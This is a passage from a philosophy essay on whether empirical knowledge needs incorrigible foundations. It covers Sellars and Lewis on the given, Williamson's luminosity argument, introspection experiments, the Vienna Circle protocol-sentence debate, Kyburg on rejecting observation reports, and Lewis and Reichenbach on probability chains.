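This leads to a dilemma. If the given is mere sensing, it is hard to see how it could support a belief, because a sensation isn't true or false and nothing follows from it. If the given is instead a judgment, such as "this is red", it depends on what the person has learned.

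Sellars then describes John, who works in a necktie shop that has just installed electric light. John says that a tie is green, but a friend takes it outside, where it is blue. After a few such mistakes, John learns to say, "It looks green." Sellars concludes that people must understand "is green" before they can understand "looks green". John could learn the cautious phrase only because he already knew what green things were and in what light to judge them. Likewise, our shopper can fall back on "it looks red to me" only because she knows something about lamps.

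Lewis would have rejected the first of the three claims, since he didn't count awareness of the given as knowledge at all. He still wanted it to support our other beliefs. Klemick, in *Sellars's Core Critique of C. I. Lewis*, quotes a late paper in which Lewis says that without "datum-facts afforded by experience" only logic would be left, and that logic can't make beliefs about the world credible. Zarębski (2017), in *Sellars and Lewis on the given and empirical knowledge*, defends Lewis on the ground that, for him, the given plays a role in knowledge only after we have interpreted it. But Lewis thought interpretations can be wrong, so this defence doesn't provide an incorrigible foundation.

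A better reply distinguishes what someone needs in order to have a thought from what she needs as a reason for it. I couldn't think that 17 is prime if nobody had taught me arithmetic, but my teachers' competence isn't a step in the proof. John had to learn about lighting to understand "it looks green", but if we ask why he thinks the tie looks green to him, all he can say is that it does. Chisholm calls such statements self-justifying, and includes "I believe that Socrates is mortal" among them.

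This seems to save the view that appearance reports don't need support from other beliefs. But the reports are still corrigible, because John could discover that his concept of green was faulty. He might, for example, have always counted turquoise as green.

### The speckled hen

Someone glances at a hen with 48 speckles in plain view. If she says "It looks to me as if there are 48", she is guessing, and if she says 47, she seems to be wrong about her own experience. Gilbert Ryle put this puzzle to Ayer, and Chisholm published it in 1942.

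Ayer's answer was that the viewer's experience contains no definite number of speckles, only many of them. This may be true of 48 speckles, but it's harder to believe about nine large, sharp ones, which most people also can't number at a glance. Other defenders of the given admit that we can't recognise 48 speckles and appeal instead to simpler features, such as there being three. Ernest Sosa raised a difficulty for this in his 2003 exchange with BonJour. The viewer has the experience and understands the number in both cases. The obvious difference is that people are good at recognising up to about four things at a glance and bad at recognising 48. If so, the security of even "it looks as if there are three" depends on a skill as well as on having the experience, and people sometimes make mistakes when they use a skill.

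### Warming up

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if a person who is in it is always in a position to know that she is. He describes someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very gradually, and feels hot by noon, considering all the while whether she feels cold. Six hours contain 21.6 million milliseconds, and she can't feel any change from one millisecond to the next.

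1. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever she feels cold, she knows it, since she is considering the question.
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Otherwise, she would be almost equally confident a millisecond later, when she was wrong, and such unreliable confidence doesn't amount to knowledge.
3. So if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold a millisecond later.
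4. She feels cold at dawn. Applying step 3 over and over, we find that she feels cold at noon.
5. But at noon she feels hot. So feeling cold isn't luminous.

This resembles the paradox in which we take one grain at a time from a heap of sand and never reach a point where it stops being a heap. Williamson replies that his second step doesn't depend on "cold" being vague, because even if we stipulated an exact boundary, she still couldn't tell whether she had just crossed it.

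Selim Berker, in *Luminosity Regained* (2008), objects that the second step assumes her confidence could stay nearly the same after the feeling had gone. If the belief and the feeling are bound together, as Shoemaker thought, she might stop believing that she felt cold exactly when she stopped feeling cold. Brian Weatherson (2004) questions Williamson's rule about unreliable confidence and suggests that a belief partly made up of the feeling itself couldn't easily have been false. Amia Srinivasan defends Williamson in *Are We Luminous?* (2015), arguing that the beliefs of creatures like us don't follow our feelings that precisely, whatever the connection between them.

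Srinivasan's answer seems right about human beings. It means that near the boundary the woman can feel cold without being able to know it. But the argument gives no reason to doubt her at dawn, when she is freezing. It also does not show that she ever makes a false report, because she might be careful enough to say nothing in the doubtful period.

### Experiments on introspection

Experimenters can't check a report against the experience itself, so they look for reports that conflict with one another or with what people can do. Eric Schwitzgebel has collected many such cases. He agrees with Daniel Dennett that no statement about one's own conscious experience is immune to error (Schwitzgebel 2007).

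One of Schwitzgebel's cases is colour in dreams. In 1942, 70.7 percent of 277 American college students said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When he gave the same questionnaire to 124 students in 2001, only 17.7 percent said so. He suspects that people had described their dreams on the model of black-and-white films and photographs, though dreams themselves may have changed. Either way, the students were reporting memories of dreams, and Lewis never thought such memories were certain.

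Another case comes from "Facial Vision" (1944), in which Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach studied how blind people avoid obstacles. Some blind people said that they felt obstacles as a pressure on the face. In the experiments, blind and blindfolded volunteers could still detect a wall with their faces covered, but they walked into it when their ears were plugged, because they had been using echoes. This shows that people can be wrong about which sense they are using, but not that they were wrong to say that obstacles felt like pressure.

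Experiments on present experience are more worrying for Lewis. In *The Limits of Color Awareness during Active, Real-World Vision* (2020), Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson gave people a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes, showed colour only near where they were looking and turned the rest of the scene grey. Even when less than 5 percent of the display was in colour, almost a third of the participants noticed nothing odd. Many people would say that they see colour all around them, and this looks like a mistake. A defender of Lewis could answer that the brain filled in the missing colours, so the scene really did look colourful to the participants.

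In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked 180 supermarket customers to taste two jams and choose one. The experimenters then secretly swapped the jams before asking customers to taste their choice again and explain it. Across this test and one with tea, customers caught no more than a third of the swaps. Even for tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they caught no more than half. Customers who missed a jam swap were therefore explaining their choice of a jam they had turned down. But their mistake could lie entirely in remembering the first taste.

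The latest evidence suggests that people also report too little. Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone and colleagues, in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), tested some 25,000 people. In a typical experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer while an unexpected object appeared on the screen. Many said afterwards that they hadn't noticed anything unusual, but they did better than chance when they had to guess where the object had been or what it looked like. Their report was wrong if they had seen the object faintly and didn't like to say so, but not if they had taken it in without any conscious experience.

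Peels (2016), in *The empirical case against introspection*, assesses five empirical arguments against introspection, including those about dreams and about mental images, whose reported vividness doesn't match people's performance on certain tasks. These arguments concern the reliability of introspection. A report can come from a very reliable source and still be open to correction, so defending incorrigible reports takes more than showing that introspection is reliable. On the other hand, most of the problem cases involve experiences that are faint, remembered or at the edge of attention. None of these experiments shows someone staring at a bright red patch and wrongly reporting that it looks red.

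### Judgments that contain an experience

The sentence "This sentence contains the word 'vase'" can't be false, because the word it is about is part of it. Some philosophers think we can make judgments about experience that work similarly. Their view is called the acquaintance view, because it holds that we are directly aware of our experiences.

David Chalmers gives the most explicit version in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003). The shopper attends to the colour she is experiencing and forms a concept whose content is that quality. She then thinks, "I am having *this*." If she had been experiencing blue, she would have had a different thought, which would also have been true. Richard Fumerton's version requires awareness of three things: the experience, the thought about it, and the fit between them. BonJour, who gave up his earlier coherentism, holds that awareness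 of an experience's content is part of having the experience, so we can compare a description directly with it, though we may compare them badly. Brie Gertler stresses that such judgments need careful attention and that most everyday reports about ourselves don't qualify.

Chalmers's judgments do well against the objections so far. The shopper hasn't classified the colour, so she can't have put it in the wrong class. Armstrong can't say that the judgment and the experience are separate, because the experience is part of the judgment. And the shopper can think "*this*" about the hen without counting its speckles.

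But an infallible judgment needn't be incorrigible, as Billon's forgetful Descartes showed. Chalmers allows that someone may try to form a concept of this kind and fail. A person who learns that she often fails has some reason to wonder whether she succeeded this time, even if she did. Her judgment also lasts only as long as the experience, and afterwards she has only a memory that there was something it was like.

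### "I am in pain" and "I exist"

"I am in pain" is a better test than "it looks magenta", because pain is hard to ignore and easy to recognise. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that whatever feels like pain is pain, whereas something can feel hot without being hot. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that people always judge their feelings correctly. In a well-known thought experiment, a blindfolded student at a fraternity initiation expects to be burned, and someone touches his neck with ice. He screams that it hurts, and a moment later says that it was only cold. He may have felt a brief pain, or he may have mistaken cold for pain because he expected a burn. The second explanation is at least possible, so expectation seems capable of producing a false "I am in pain".

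A brain scanner might be able to correct a person's sincere report of pain. If such reports are wrong once in 1,000 times and the scanner is independently wrong once in 100,000 times, then when the two disagree, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the person is wrong. An infallibilist will reply that the true error rate for people is zero, and can add that the engineers must have calibrated the scanner against people's reports. This reply is good when the person has a crushed finger, since finding no pain there would be evidence that the scanner was faulty. It is weaker when the person is half asleep and unsure whether his tooth aches, because the engineers could calibrate the scanner on clear cases and then use it on unclear ones.

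Armstrong added that even "I am in pain now" takes time to say, so by the end of the sentence the speaker is relying on memory for how he felt at the beginning. This matters little when the pain is as obvious as that of a crushed finger, but it is a problem for the claim that the report could not be wrong.

"I exist" avoids most of these problems. It is true whenever someone thinks it, and thinking it doesn't require classifying a feeling or remembering how the feeling began. A person can also make the judgment again whenever she likes, so she needn't store it. Misleading evidence against it is possible, since some patients doubt their own existence and a few philosophers have argued that there are no persons. But anyone who considers such evidence can notice that she must exist to consider it. Georg Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century physicist, thought Descartes was entitled only to "there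 is thinking", as we say "there is lightning". Even if he was right, the thinker could still keep "something exists".

"I exist" is the best candidate yet for a premise that nobody could ever have good reason to give up, but it is probably not an empirical judgment. No particular experience supports it, and a mind that could think but felt nothing would be equally entitled to it. It seems safe largely because of how the word "I" works. Similarly, a lost hiker can truly say "I am here now" without knowing where he is.

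### From "it looks red" to "it is red"

A shopper may want to know whether a vase will match her tablecloth, but nothing about the vase follows logically from "it looks red to me". Lewis tried to connect statements about objects to reports of experience by analysing the former as endless sets of predictions about experience. For example, "There are granite steps before me" would imply that if I seem to walk towards them, they will seem to get bigger. If such predictions come true, the statement gains support.

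Chisholm objected in 1948, and Quine in 1951, that these predictions don't follow from the statement alone. "The vase is red" doesn't imply that the vase will look red, because under green lamps it would look almost black. To get the prediction, we have to add that the light is normal and that the observer's eyes are working. These are claims about the world, and they can be wrong like any others. Lewis wrote that if the objection were correct, his kind of empiricism would be "altogether indefensible".

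In *The Myth of the Given*, Chisholm concludes that knowledge of the world can't rest on appearances alone and also needs rules of evidence, which tell us when an appearance justifies a belief about something else. For memory, he tentatively suggests that if we seem to remember something, we are justified in believing that we do, as long as it doesn't conflict with anything else we seem to remember. He thinks perception needs a similar rule but that nobody has yet stated one satisfactorily. Phenomenal conservatism, a more recent view, covers all such cases with the rule that if something seems to you to be so, you have some reason to believe it unless something counts against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* notes that the view's supporters don't regard appearances as infallible.

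Rules like these let the shopper infer that the vase is red only until she hears about the lamps. Then she has to give up that conclusion, even though the vase still looks red to her. So an incorrigible premise wouldn't have made her belief about the vase incorrigible.

Chalmers's judgments are even less useful. To apply the rule that things which look red are usually red, the shopper has to judge that the vase looks *red*, and "I am having *this*" doesn't describe how the vase looks. Reichenbach raised this difficulty in 1938, arguing that we can't establish any relations between different things unless we give them the same label. If she labels her experience "red", she can use the rule, but she can also make the kind of mistake Austin described with magenta. She also can't work out from "I exist" whether there is a vase.

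## How can observations test theories if observation reports can be rejected?

The shopper may have to withdraw "the vase is red", and perhaps even "it looks red to me". Scientists may likewise have to withdraw their observation reports, yet they use these reports to test theories. If scientists may reject a report that conflicts with a theory, it is unclear how an observation could ever count against the theory.

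The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists led by Moritz Schlick, called the observation records that scientists check theories against *protocol sentences*. In the early 1930s, its members disagreed about whether a scientist could ever have reason to reject one.

### Carnap and Neurath

The logician Rudolf Carnap at first thought that observation reports could not be rejected. On his early view, a person's protocol records what is given in her experience. She tests a theory by deriving protocol sentences from it and checking whether they are in her protocol. If the theory conflicts with her protocol, she must change the theory, because protocol sentences, in words that *Carnap's Turn to the Thing Language* quotes, "are not in need of confirmation".

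The social scientist Otto Neurath replied that protocol sentences are ordinary factual sentences, which scientists can strike out like any others. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he imagines a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon writes that the only thing in the room at 3:16 was a table he perceived, and with his right, that the only thing was a bird. Science can't include both sentences, so scientists must reject at least one, though they may not know which. Neurath then asks why scientists shouldn't sometimes drop a protocol sentence that conflicts with accepted laws, even if it takes a long argument to show the conflict.

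Neurath's model of a complete protocol sentence has several layers, each of which can be wrong in its own way. It is Otto's note, at 3:17, of what he said to himself at 3:16, namely that he had perceived a table in the room at 3:15.

| What the layer records | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Otto made this note at 3:17 | Someone forged the note or copied it wrongly |
| He said this to himself at 3:16 | He thought "bird" and wrote "table" to amuse himself |
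| He perceived a table at 3:15 | He was dreaming or hallucinating |
| There was a table in the room | He mistook a crate for a table |

Uebel (1993), in *Neurath's Protocol Statements*, reads each layer as a condition that a report must meet before scientists accept it as data. Nottelmann (2006), in *Otto Neurath on the Structure of Protocol Sentences*, finds parts of this reading problematic, but the layers have a practical use. If Otto turns out to have had a fever, we can reject the sentence about the table and keep the sentence about the note. We can still accept that he reported a table, and his fever explains why he did.

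Neurath also denied that a person's own protocols have any special authority. He describes a man who has lost his sight and his memory and reads his old notes with a special apparatus. The notes are like a stranger's to him, and Neurath thinks everyone stands in the same relation to what they wrote yesterday. He imagines a sorting machine whose gears are the laws and other sentences that scientists accept. When someone feeds in a protocol sentence that contradicts them, a bell rings. The scientists must then either replace that sentence or rebuild the machine. It makes no difference whose sentence it was, and the bell doesn't indicate which option they should choose.

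Carnap thought that he and Neurath were describing two legitimate ways to set up the language of science. *On Protocol Sentences* (Carnap 1987, a translation of his 1932 reply to Neurath) describes a machine that displays numbered discs. Discs 1 and 4 appear together only in light rain, and discs 1 and 5 only in heavy rain, so we write a dictionary in which 1 means "it is raining", 4 means "lightly" and 5 means "hard". If the machine one day shows 1, 4 and 5 together, we correct the dictionary and keep the record of the discs, because the discs aren't sentences of our language and so don't contradict each other. We could instead paint "it is raining" on the first disc. The machine would then produce sentences of our language, which could be false and which we could strike out, as Neurath proposed.

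With the first method, nobody ever has to correct a protocol, but only because the discs are not claims until someone translates them. The translation is what tests the theory, and it can be wrong. Carnap conceded the main point in the same reply, where, according to *Carnap's Turn to the Thing Language*, he called the belief in irrefutable protocol sentences a remnant of "absolutism".

### Schlick's affirmations

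Schlick thought his colleagues had cut science off from the facts. Neurath held that we can compare sentences only with other sentences, and that a sentence is true if it fits the ones we accept. Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, objects that a consistent fairy tale would then be as true as a chemistry textbook. The storyteller could avoid conflict with other sentences by setting the tale on a distant star, or by demanding that everyone else's sentences change to fit it. *Hidden Agendas Knowledge and Verification* describes a related dispute about a guidebook. Schlick wanted to check its description of a cathedral's spires by looking at the cathedral, and his colleagues suspected that the idea of comparing a sentence with a building was metaphysical.

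A fairy tale is a good objection to the view that truth is just agreement among sentences, because its sentences can agree with each other as well as a textbook's do. The obvious way to distinguish them is that the textbook's sentences come from observation. But a sentence can come from observation without being certain. *Carnap's Turn to the Thing Language* makes this point in defence of Carnap's later position that protocols rest on experience and can be revised in light of further experience.

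Schlick wanted certainty as well. He imagined that all his books and teachers agreed with one another but contradicted his own observations. He thought Neurath's view would require him to give up those observations because they were outnumbered. He would rather conclude that everyone else was dreaming, and exclaim "What I see, I see!"

Schlick found this certainty in what he called *Konstatierungen*, or "affirmations", which are momentary judgments such as "here now blue" or "here two black points coincide". I can understand "there is a table next door" without knowing whether it is true. But Schlick thought I can understand "here now blue" only by attending to what "here" and "now" point to, so by the time I understand it I have already checked it.

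Austin's example of magenta gives some reason to doubt this. But even if Schlick was right, nobody can store an affirmation and use it as a premise later. Suppose an astronomer looks through a telescope and judges "here now a point of light on the cross wires". The next morning she needs this observation for a calculation. If she wrote down those exact words, "here" and "now" no longer pick out what she saw. If instead she wrote that she had seen a point of light on the cross wires at 11:04 on 3 April, the words keep their meaning, but they express a different judgment, one about the past, and she may have misread the clock or written down the wrong thing.

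Schlick accepted this. We can't build on affirmations, he wrote, because "they are gone the moment one begins to construct". He thought they mattered at the end of an inquiry, when a scientist checks a prediction and has the satisfaction of finding that it has come true. But that verdict also lasts only a moment. To say that a theory passed its test last night, or that it has passed five tests and failed none, the astronomer needs records of the kind Neurath described, and she has to remember correctly what the theory predicted.

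### Popper and Quine

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper complained that Neurath gave no rules for striking out protocol sentences, so anyone could save any theory by striking out the ones that contradicted it. Popper proposed to test theories against *basic statements*, by which he meant statements that some observable thing or event occurs at a particular place and time. For example, the basic statement "there is a blue crow in the churchyard now" contradicts "all crows are black". Unlike Neurath's protocols, it doesn't mention anyone's perceptions.

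If somebody doubts the report of a blue crow, scientists can derive further statements from it and test those. For instance, a feather from the bird should still look blue in the laboratory. This process has no logical end point. It stops when the investigators decide to accept some statement, usually one so easy to test that they readily agree on it, and they may reopen the question later. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict. Scientists therefore adopt basic statements as premises without taking them to be certain.

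Popper added that a few stray reports don't refute a theory, and that its critics must find an effect that others can reproduce. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how long the theory's defenders may keep questioning a report they dislike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, Popper could offer no rational theory of when to accept a basic statement, because that would have required the psychology of perception, which he wanted to keep out. Neurath thought that Popper put too much faith in the precision and finality of a logical method.

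In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with our beliefs, we can restore consistency by revising different ones. Someone who seems to see a blue crow can give up "all crows are black", dismiss the sighting as a hallucination, or in principle even change a law of logic. Quine concluded that we can keep any statement if we change enough others, and that no statement is immune to revision.

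Of these repairs, Quine favoured those that disturb our other beliefs least and leave the whole system simple. Schlick had already objected to a rule of this kind. He argued that we can't ask which change is smallest until we know which statements to include, and if we include everything that anyone has asserted, we include jokes and lies. Quine could answer that sensory stimulation prompts the statements at the edge of the system, but not jokes and lies. But we still can't tell from his rule how many blue crows it would take to outweigh a generalization that has served us well.

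### Saving a theory by rejecting reports

Neurath, Popper and Quine therefore all face this objection:

1. An observation counts against a theory only if someone accepts a report of it.
2. Anyone may reject any report as mistaken.
3. So anyone can keep any theory, whatever people observe, by rejecting every report that conflicts with it.

As a matter of logic, it seems that any theory can be kept by rejecting the observation reports that conflict with it. The best reply is to explain why rejecting the reports is sometimes worse than giving up the theory. Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher who worked on probability, gave the most detailed explanation. In *Giving up Certainties*, Kyburg (1991) grants that people willing to disregard experience could believe any theory they liked, "like the seers of old". People who never generalized would never have to admit a mistaken observation, but they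 could predict nothing. Everyone else has to accept some generalizations and admit some mistaken observations.

Kyburg uses the example of black crows. To add numbers to it, suppose birdwatchers report 1,000 crows, 980 of them black and 20 blue. The reports alone don't show that any of them is mistaken. But if we accept that all crows are black, at least 20 reports must be mistaken, because each bird reported as a blue crow either wasn't a crow or wasn't blue.

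Kyburg uses two principles to turn this into rates of error. The first is to attribute no more error to our observations than our view of the world requires, so we assume that the other 980 reports are right and that each of the 20 contains only one mistake. The second is to spread the mistakes as evenly as possible over the kinds of mistake people could have made, so we assume that the birdwatchers mistook another bird for a crow 10 times and got the colour wrong 10 times. Ten misidentified birds in 1,000 is an error rate of 1 percent for judgments that something is a crow, though we don't learn which ten were misidentified.

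The 20 reports also stay on record. Kyburg (1992), in *Convention, Confirmation, and Credibility*, distinguishes the fact that someone wrote "blue crow" in her notebook from the claim that there was a blue crow. The claim may be false, but no responsible scientist would erase the entry. This makes it harder to save a theory by rejecting reports. Each time someone defending the theory that all crows are black dismisses a sighting, he has to count it as another mistake and trust other reports of the same kind a little less.

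Kyburg calls the notebook entries incorrigible, but this seems too strong. "She wrote 'blue crow' on Tuesday" is itself an empirical judgment, and someone could have forged the entry or misread the handwriting. "Settled premise" would be a better term.

Suppose next that we rely on a report only if reports of its kind are right at least 95 percent of the time. With 20 blue crows on record, reports of crows easily meet this standard. If a reliable neighbour says there is a crow behind the barn, we can conclude that there is a black bird there. But if 200 of the 1,000 reports describe blue crows, we can keep "all crows are black" only by assuming that observers misidentified 100 birds, an error rate of 10 percent. We could then no longer rely on reports that something is a crow, so we could hardly ever apply the generalization. If we give it up, we can take all 1,000 reports at face value and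 conclude that about 80 percent of crows are black. This doesn't let us predict the colour of the next crow with confidence, but it is more useful than a generalization we can't apply. On Kyburg's view, we should choose the assumptions that give us more dependable predictions.

He also puts the point in terms of improbability. Someone who thinks that all swans are white can reasonably assume that a student who reports a counterexample has made a mistake. When many people report counterexamples, he has to assume that they all made unlikely mistakes. If birdwatchers get about 1 record in 100 wrong, judging by birds that experts have examined afterwards, then 1,000 records of crows should contain about 10 mistakes. If all crows are black but 60 of the records describe blue ones, and the mistakes are independent, the odds against that many mistakes are more than a trillion trillion to one. If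 we stop believing that all crows are black, we no longer have to believe that anything so improbable happened. This calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, because if all 60 people saw the same escaped parrot, one mistake could account for all their reports.

On Kyburg's account, we reject reports of blue crows until there are too many of them, and then we suddenly reject the generalization that all crows are black. The generalization contradicts even one accepted report, so we can't accept both and gradually shift our confidence from one to the other. But if a theory implies that a liquid will be at 55 degrees and a reliable thermometer reads 75, physicists may reject the theory after that one reading, because their wider theory implies that they could repeat a genuine result as often as they liked.

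The same reasoning can favour a generalization that conflicts with nearly all our observations. Suppose a carpenter measures two rods as 10.1 cm and 20.2 cm, lays them end to end, and measures 30.2 cm. Either lengths don't add up or at least one of the measurements was slightly off. Careful measurements almost always disagree in this way, and everyone attributes the mismatch to measurement error. According to Kyburg, we do this because the errors are small, so we lose little by admitting them, while the rule that lengths add up lets us predict the length of any combination of rods without measuring it.

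The advantage is less clear with crows. "About 98 percent of crows are black" predicts nearly as well as "all crows are black", and it doesn't require us to reject any reports. Somebody with only 20 blue crows to explain could therefore reasonably accept either generalization. Kyburg's theory is most convincing when a generalization either greatly improves our predictions or requires us to attribute a great deal of error to our observations.

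### Who counts as a competent observer?

Kyburg leaves open how reliable a report must be, which predictions matter and how bad each kind of error is. He thinks these depend on the context, but he postpones the question of how to derive them from it. The choices are manageable when we are checking whether an instrument is working, but much harder when we are deciding which of two scientific theories to accept. Kyburg also concedes that the second principle is less natural than the first. Birdwatchers may be far better at judging colours than species, in which case we shouldn't blame both kinds of judgement equally.

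We also need to know whose reports go into the notebooks, a problem the Vienna Circle had already met. When Edgar Zilsel, an associate of the Circle, pressed Carnap on which protocol sentences are true, Carnap answered that they are the ones scientists write down. That answer leaves open who counts as a scientist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), Carnap, Neurath and Carl Hempel admitted that they couldn't define science independently of the practice of scientists of "our culture", which exasperated both Zilsel and Schlick.

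In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), Quine suggested that an observation sentence is one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. "It is raining" meets this condition. "There are gram-negative bacteria on this slide" meets it only if we limit the speakers to people with the right training, which requires someone to decide who counts as trained.

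Kyburg thinks that a histologist at a microscope can observe bacteria as directly as other people observe alligators, and that her error rate shows whether we should rely on her. This is better than asking whether she belongs to our culture, but error rates depend on how we group the observers. Suppose that one birdwatcher, Ann, reported 40 crows and wrote all 20 reports of blue ones. If we pool her reports with everyone else's, only 2 percent of the 1,000 contain a mistake, and we can go on believing that all crows are black. If we consider her separately, half of her reports contain a mistake, and we will probably stop using her notebook. Yet she may be the only birdwatcher who has visited the island where the blue crows live. We can't use her error rate to decide whether she saw blue crows, because we calculated it by assuming that all crows are black.

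In the eighteenth century many learned people doubted that stones fell from the sky, and most witnesses were country people. When villagers at Lucé in France said they had seen a stone fall in 1768, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues examined it and concluded that it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went there and found that witnesses from many villages, who differed in occupation and interests, gave the same account. His report convinced most scientists that stones do fall from the sky. It also gave them reason to think that the villagers at Lucé had been better observers than Lavoisier supposed.

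## Does probable knowledge need something certain beneath it?

If scientists may have to reject any report, the most they can say for a theory is that it is probable. C. I. Lewis accepted this, writing in *Mind and the World Order* (1929) that our knowledge of nature is only ever a knowledge of probabilities. But he also held that nothing can be probable unless something else is certain. If he was right, anyone who gives up premises that are certain has to give up probable conclusions too, and the shopper can't even say that her vase is probably red.

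Lewis was thinking of chains of evidence. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) illustrate such chains with a bacterium called Barbara. A biologist thinks that Barbara probably has a certain trait, because daughters usually inherit it and Barbara's mother probably had it. She thinks the mother probably had it because the grandmother probably did, and so on back.

1. "A is probable" is short for "A is probable given B", where B is the evidence.
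2. If B is itself only probable, we find the probability of A by multiplying the probability of A given B by the probability of B.
3. If B's evidence is also only probable, we have to multiply again, and so on for as long as the chain lasts.
4. Each number we multiply by is less than 1, so in an endless chain the product shrinks to 0.
5. So unless the chain ends in something certain, nothing is probable.

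If each link has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.37 after 100 links and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

David Hume had described a similar regress in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. When we judge that something is probable, we should also ask how reliable that judgment is, then how reliable our second judgment is, and so on. Hume thought that this required "a continual diminution, and at last a total extinction of belief and evidence". But *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) points out that zero, for Hume, means having no belief either way. For Lewis it means that A is certainly false, which is much stranger, because an endless chain of good evidence for a claim would then refute it.

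### Lewis and Reichenbach, 1930 to 1953

Hans Reichenbach read Lewis's book soon after it came out and wrote to him in July 1930, and the two men corresponded for a decade. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach described knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". Lewis wasn't persuaded, and in 1946 he repeated that if anything is to be probable, something must be certain.

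Bertrand Russell, apparently unaware of Lewis's argument, used the same multiplication in *Human Knowledge* (1948). Reichenbach wrote to him in March 1949 that it was a mistake, and Russell admitted it within a month. In December 1951 Reichenbach raised the same objection with Lewis, at the symposium where they also argued about appearance reports. He called Lewis's demand for certainty "a remnant of rationalism". Lewis replied that he was the one defending empiricism. Reichenbach seemed to think that enough probabilities could hold each other up by leaning together, but Lewis thought that "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat".

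Lewis also said that the correction wouldn't help Reichenbach unless he could prove that an endless chain of probabilities converges to a number other than 0. Lewis doubted that anyone could. Reichenbach died in April 1953 without offering a proof.

### The missing term

Lewis's mistake is in step 2. Barbara may have the trait even if her mother lacked it, since the trait can also arise afresh. To find the probability that Barbara has it, we have to count both possibilities, using what mathematicians call the rule of total probability:

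P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not-B) × P(not-B)

Here P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. Suppose that a daughter has the trait with probability 0.99 if her mother had it and 0.04 if her mother didn't, and that Barbara's mother had it with probability 0.7. The probability that Barbara has it is then 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.705. Lewis's method leaves out the second term and gives 0.693. Richard Jeffrey later based a rule for learning from uncertain evidence on the full sum.

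He calculated the probability that Barbara and her mother both have the trait. For a longer chain, his product is the probability that every ancestor in it had the trait as well. That probability does shrink to 0 as the chain grows, but Barbara can have the trait even if some of her ancestors didn't.

The error is small at one link, but it grows with the length of the chain. *Probability without certainty* (2005), an earlier paper by Atkinson and Peijnenburg, gives a quick argument that Lewis's conclusion can't be right. The probability that Barbara has the trait is a weighted average of 0.99 and 0.04, so it is at least 0.04, however long the chain. Lewis's method would also give a probability of 0 that Barbara lacks the trait, because a daughter whose mother lacked it will lack it too with probability 0.96, and multiplying 0.96 by itself forever also gives 0. But the probabilities of having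 and lacking the trait have to add up to 1.

To find the right answer for an endless chain, we can rewrite the rule as P(A) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(B), where 0.95 is the difference between 0.99 and 0.04. The same formula gives P(B) from the probability for the grandmother. If we keep substituting, we get

P(A) = 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.95² × 0.04 + …

This is a geometric series, and it adds up to 0.04 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.8.

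We can check this by imagining 1,000 bacteria, 800 of them with the trait, that each have one daughter. Of the 800 daughters of mothers with the trait, 1 percent, or 8, lack it. Of the other 200 daughters, 4 percent, also 8, have it. So 800 of the daughters have the trait, and the proportion stays the same from one generation to the next.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg thereby give the proof Lewis asked for, and show that it also works for many chains whose numbers differ from link to link. Every term in the series contains the 0.04 that Lewis left out, so all of the 0.8 depends on it.

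### Why the ground fades

Suppose the chain stops at some ancestor, and call the claim that this ancestor had the trait the *ground*. The table gives the probability that Barbara has the trait, first if the ground is certainly true and then if it is certainly false.

| Links between Barbara and the ground | Ground certainly true | Ground certainly false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
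| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the ground concerns Barbara's mother, it makes a difference of 0.95. If it concerns her grandmother, it can affect Barbara only through her mother, so the difference is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Each further link multiplies the difference by 0.95 again, which leaves 0.60 after 10 links and 0.006 after 100. The ground's influence on the conclusion therefore shrinks to 0 along the chain, but the probability of the conclusion does not. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this loss of influence "fading foundations".

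James Van Cleve studied the debate in 1977 and sided with Lewis. Atkinson and Peijnenburg report that he thought an endless series of applications of the rule was vicious because "we must complete it before we can determine any probability at all". The table suggests otherwise. Someone who knows the probabilities for the first 10 links, and nothing about earlier ancestors, can say that the answer lies between 0.32 and 0.92. After 100 links, she can say that it lies between 0.795 and 0.802. She never has to complete the series, because the rest of it can't move the answer outside the range she has already found.

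### Chains that need their ground

Lewis's multiplication is correct when A can't be true unless B is. Suppose a scribe copies a manuscript, another scribe copies that copy, and so on, and nobody corrects mistakes. A copy is then free of errors only if the one before it was. If each scribe has a 0.99 chance of adding no errors, the hundredth copy has at most a 37 percent chance of being perfect, and in an endless series the chance is 0. The philosopher Dennis Dieks has suggested that Lewis had only chains like this in mind. Atkinson and Peijnenburg find it odd that Lewis never said so, since Reichenbach's objection gave him a good opportunity.

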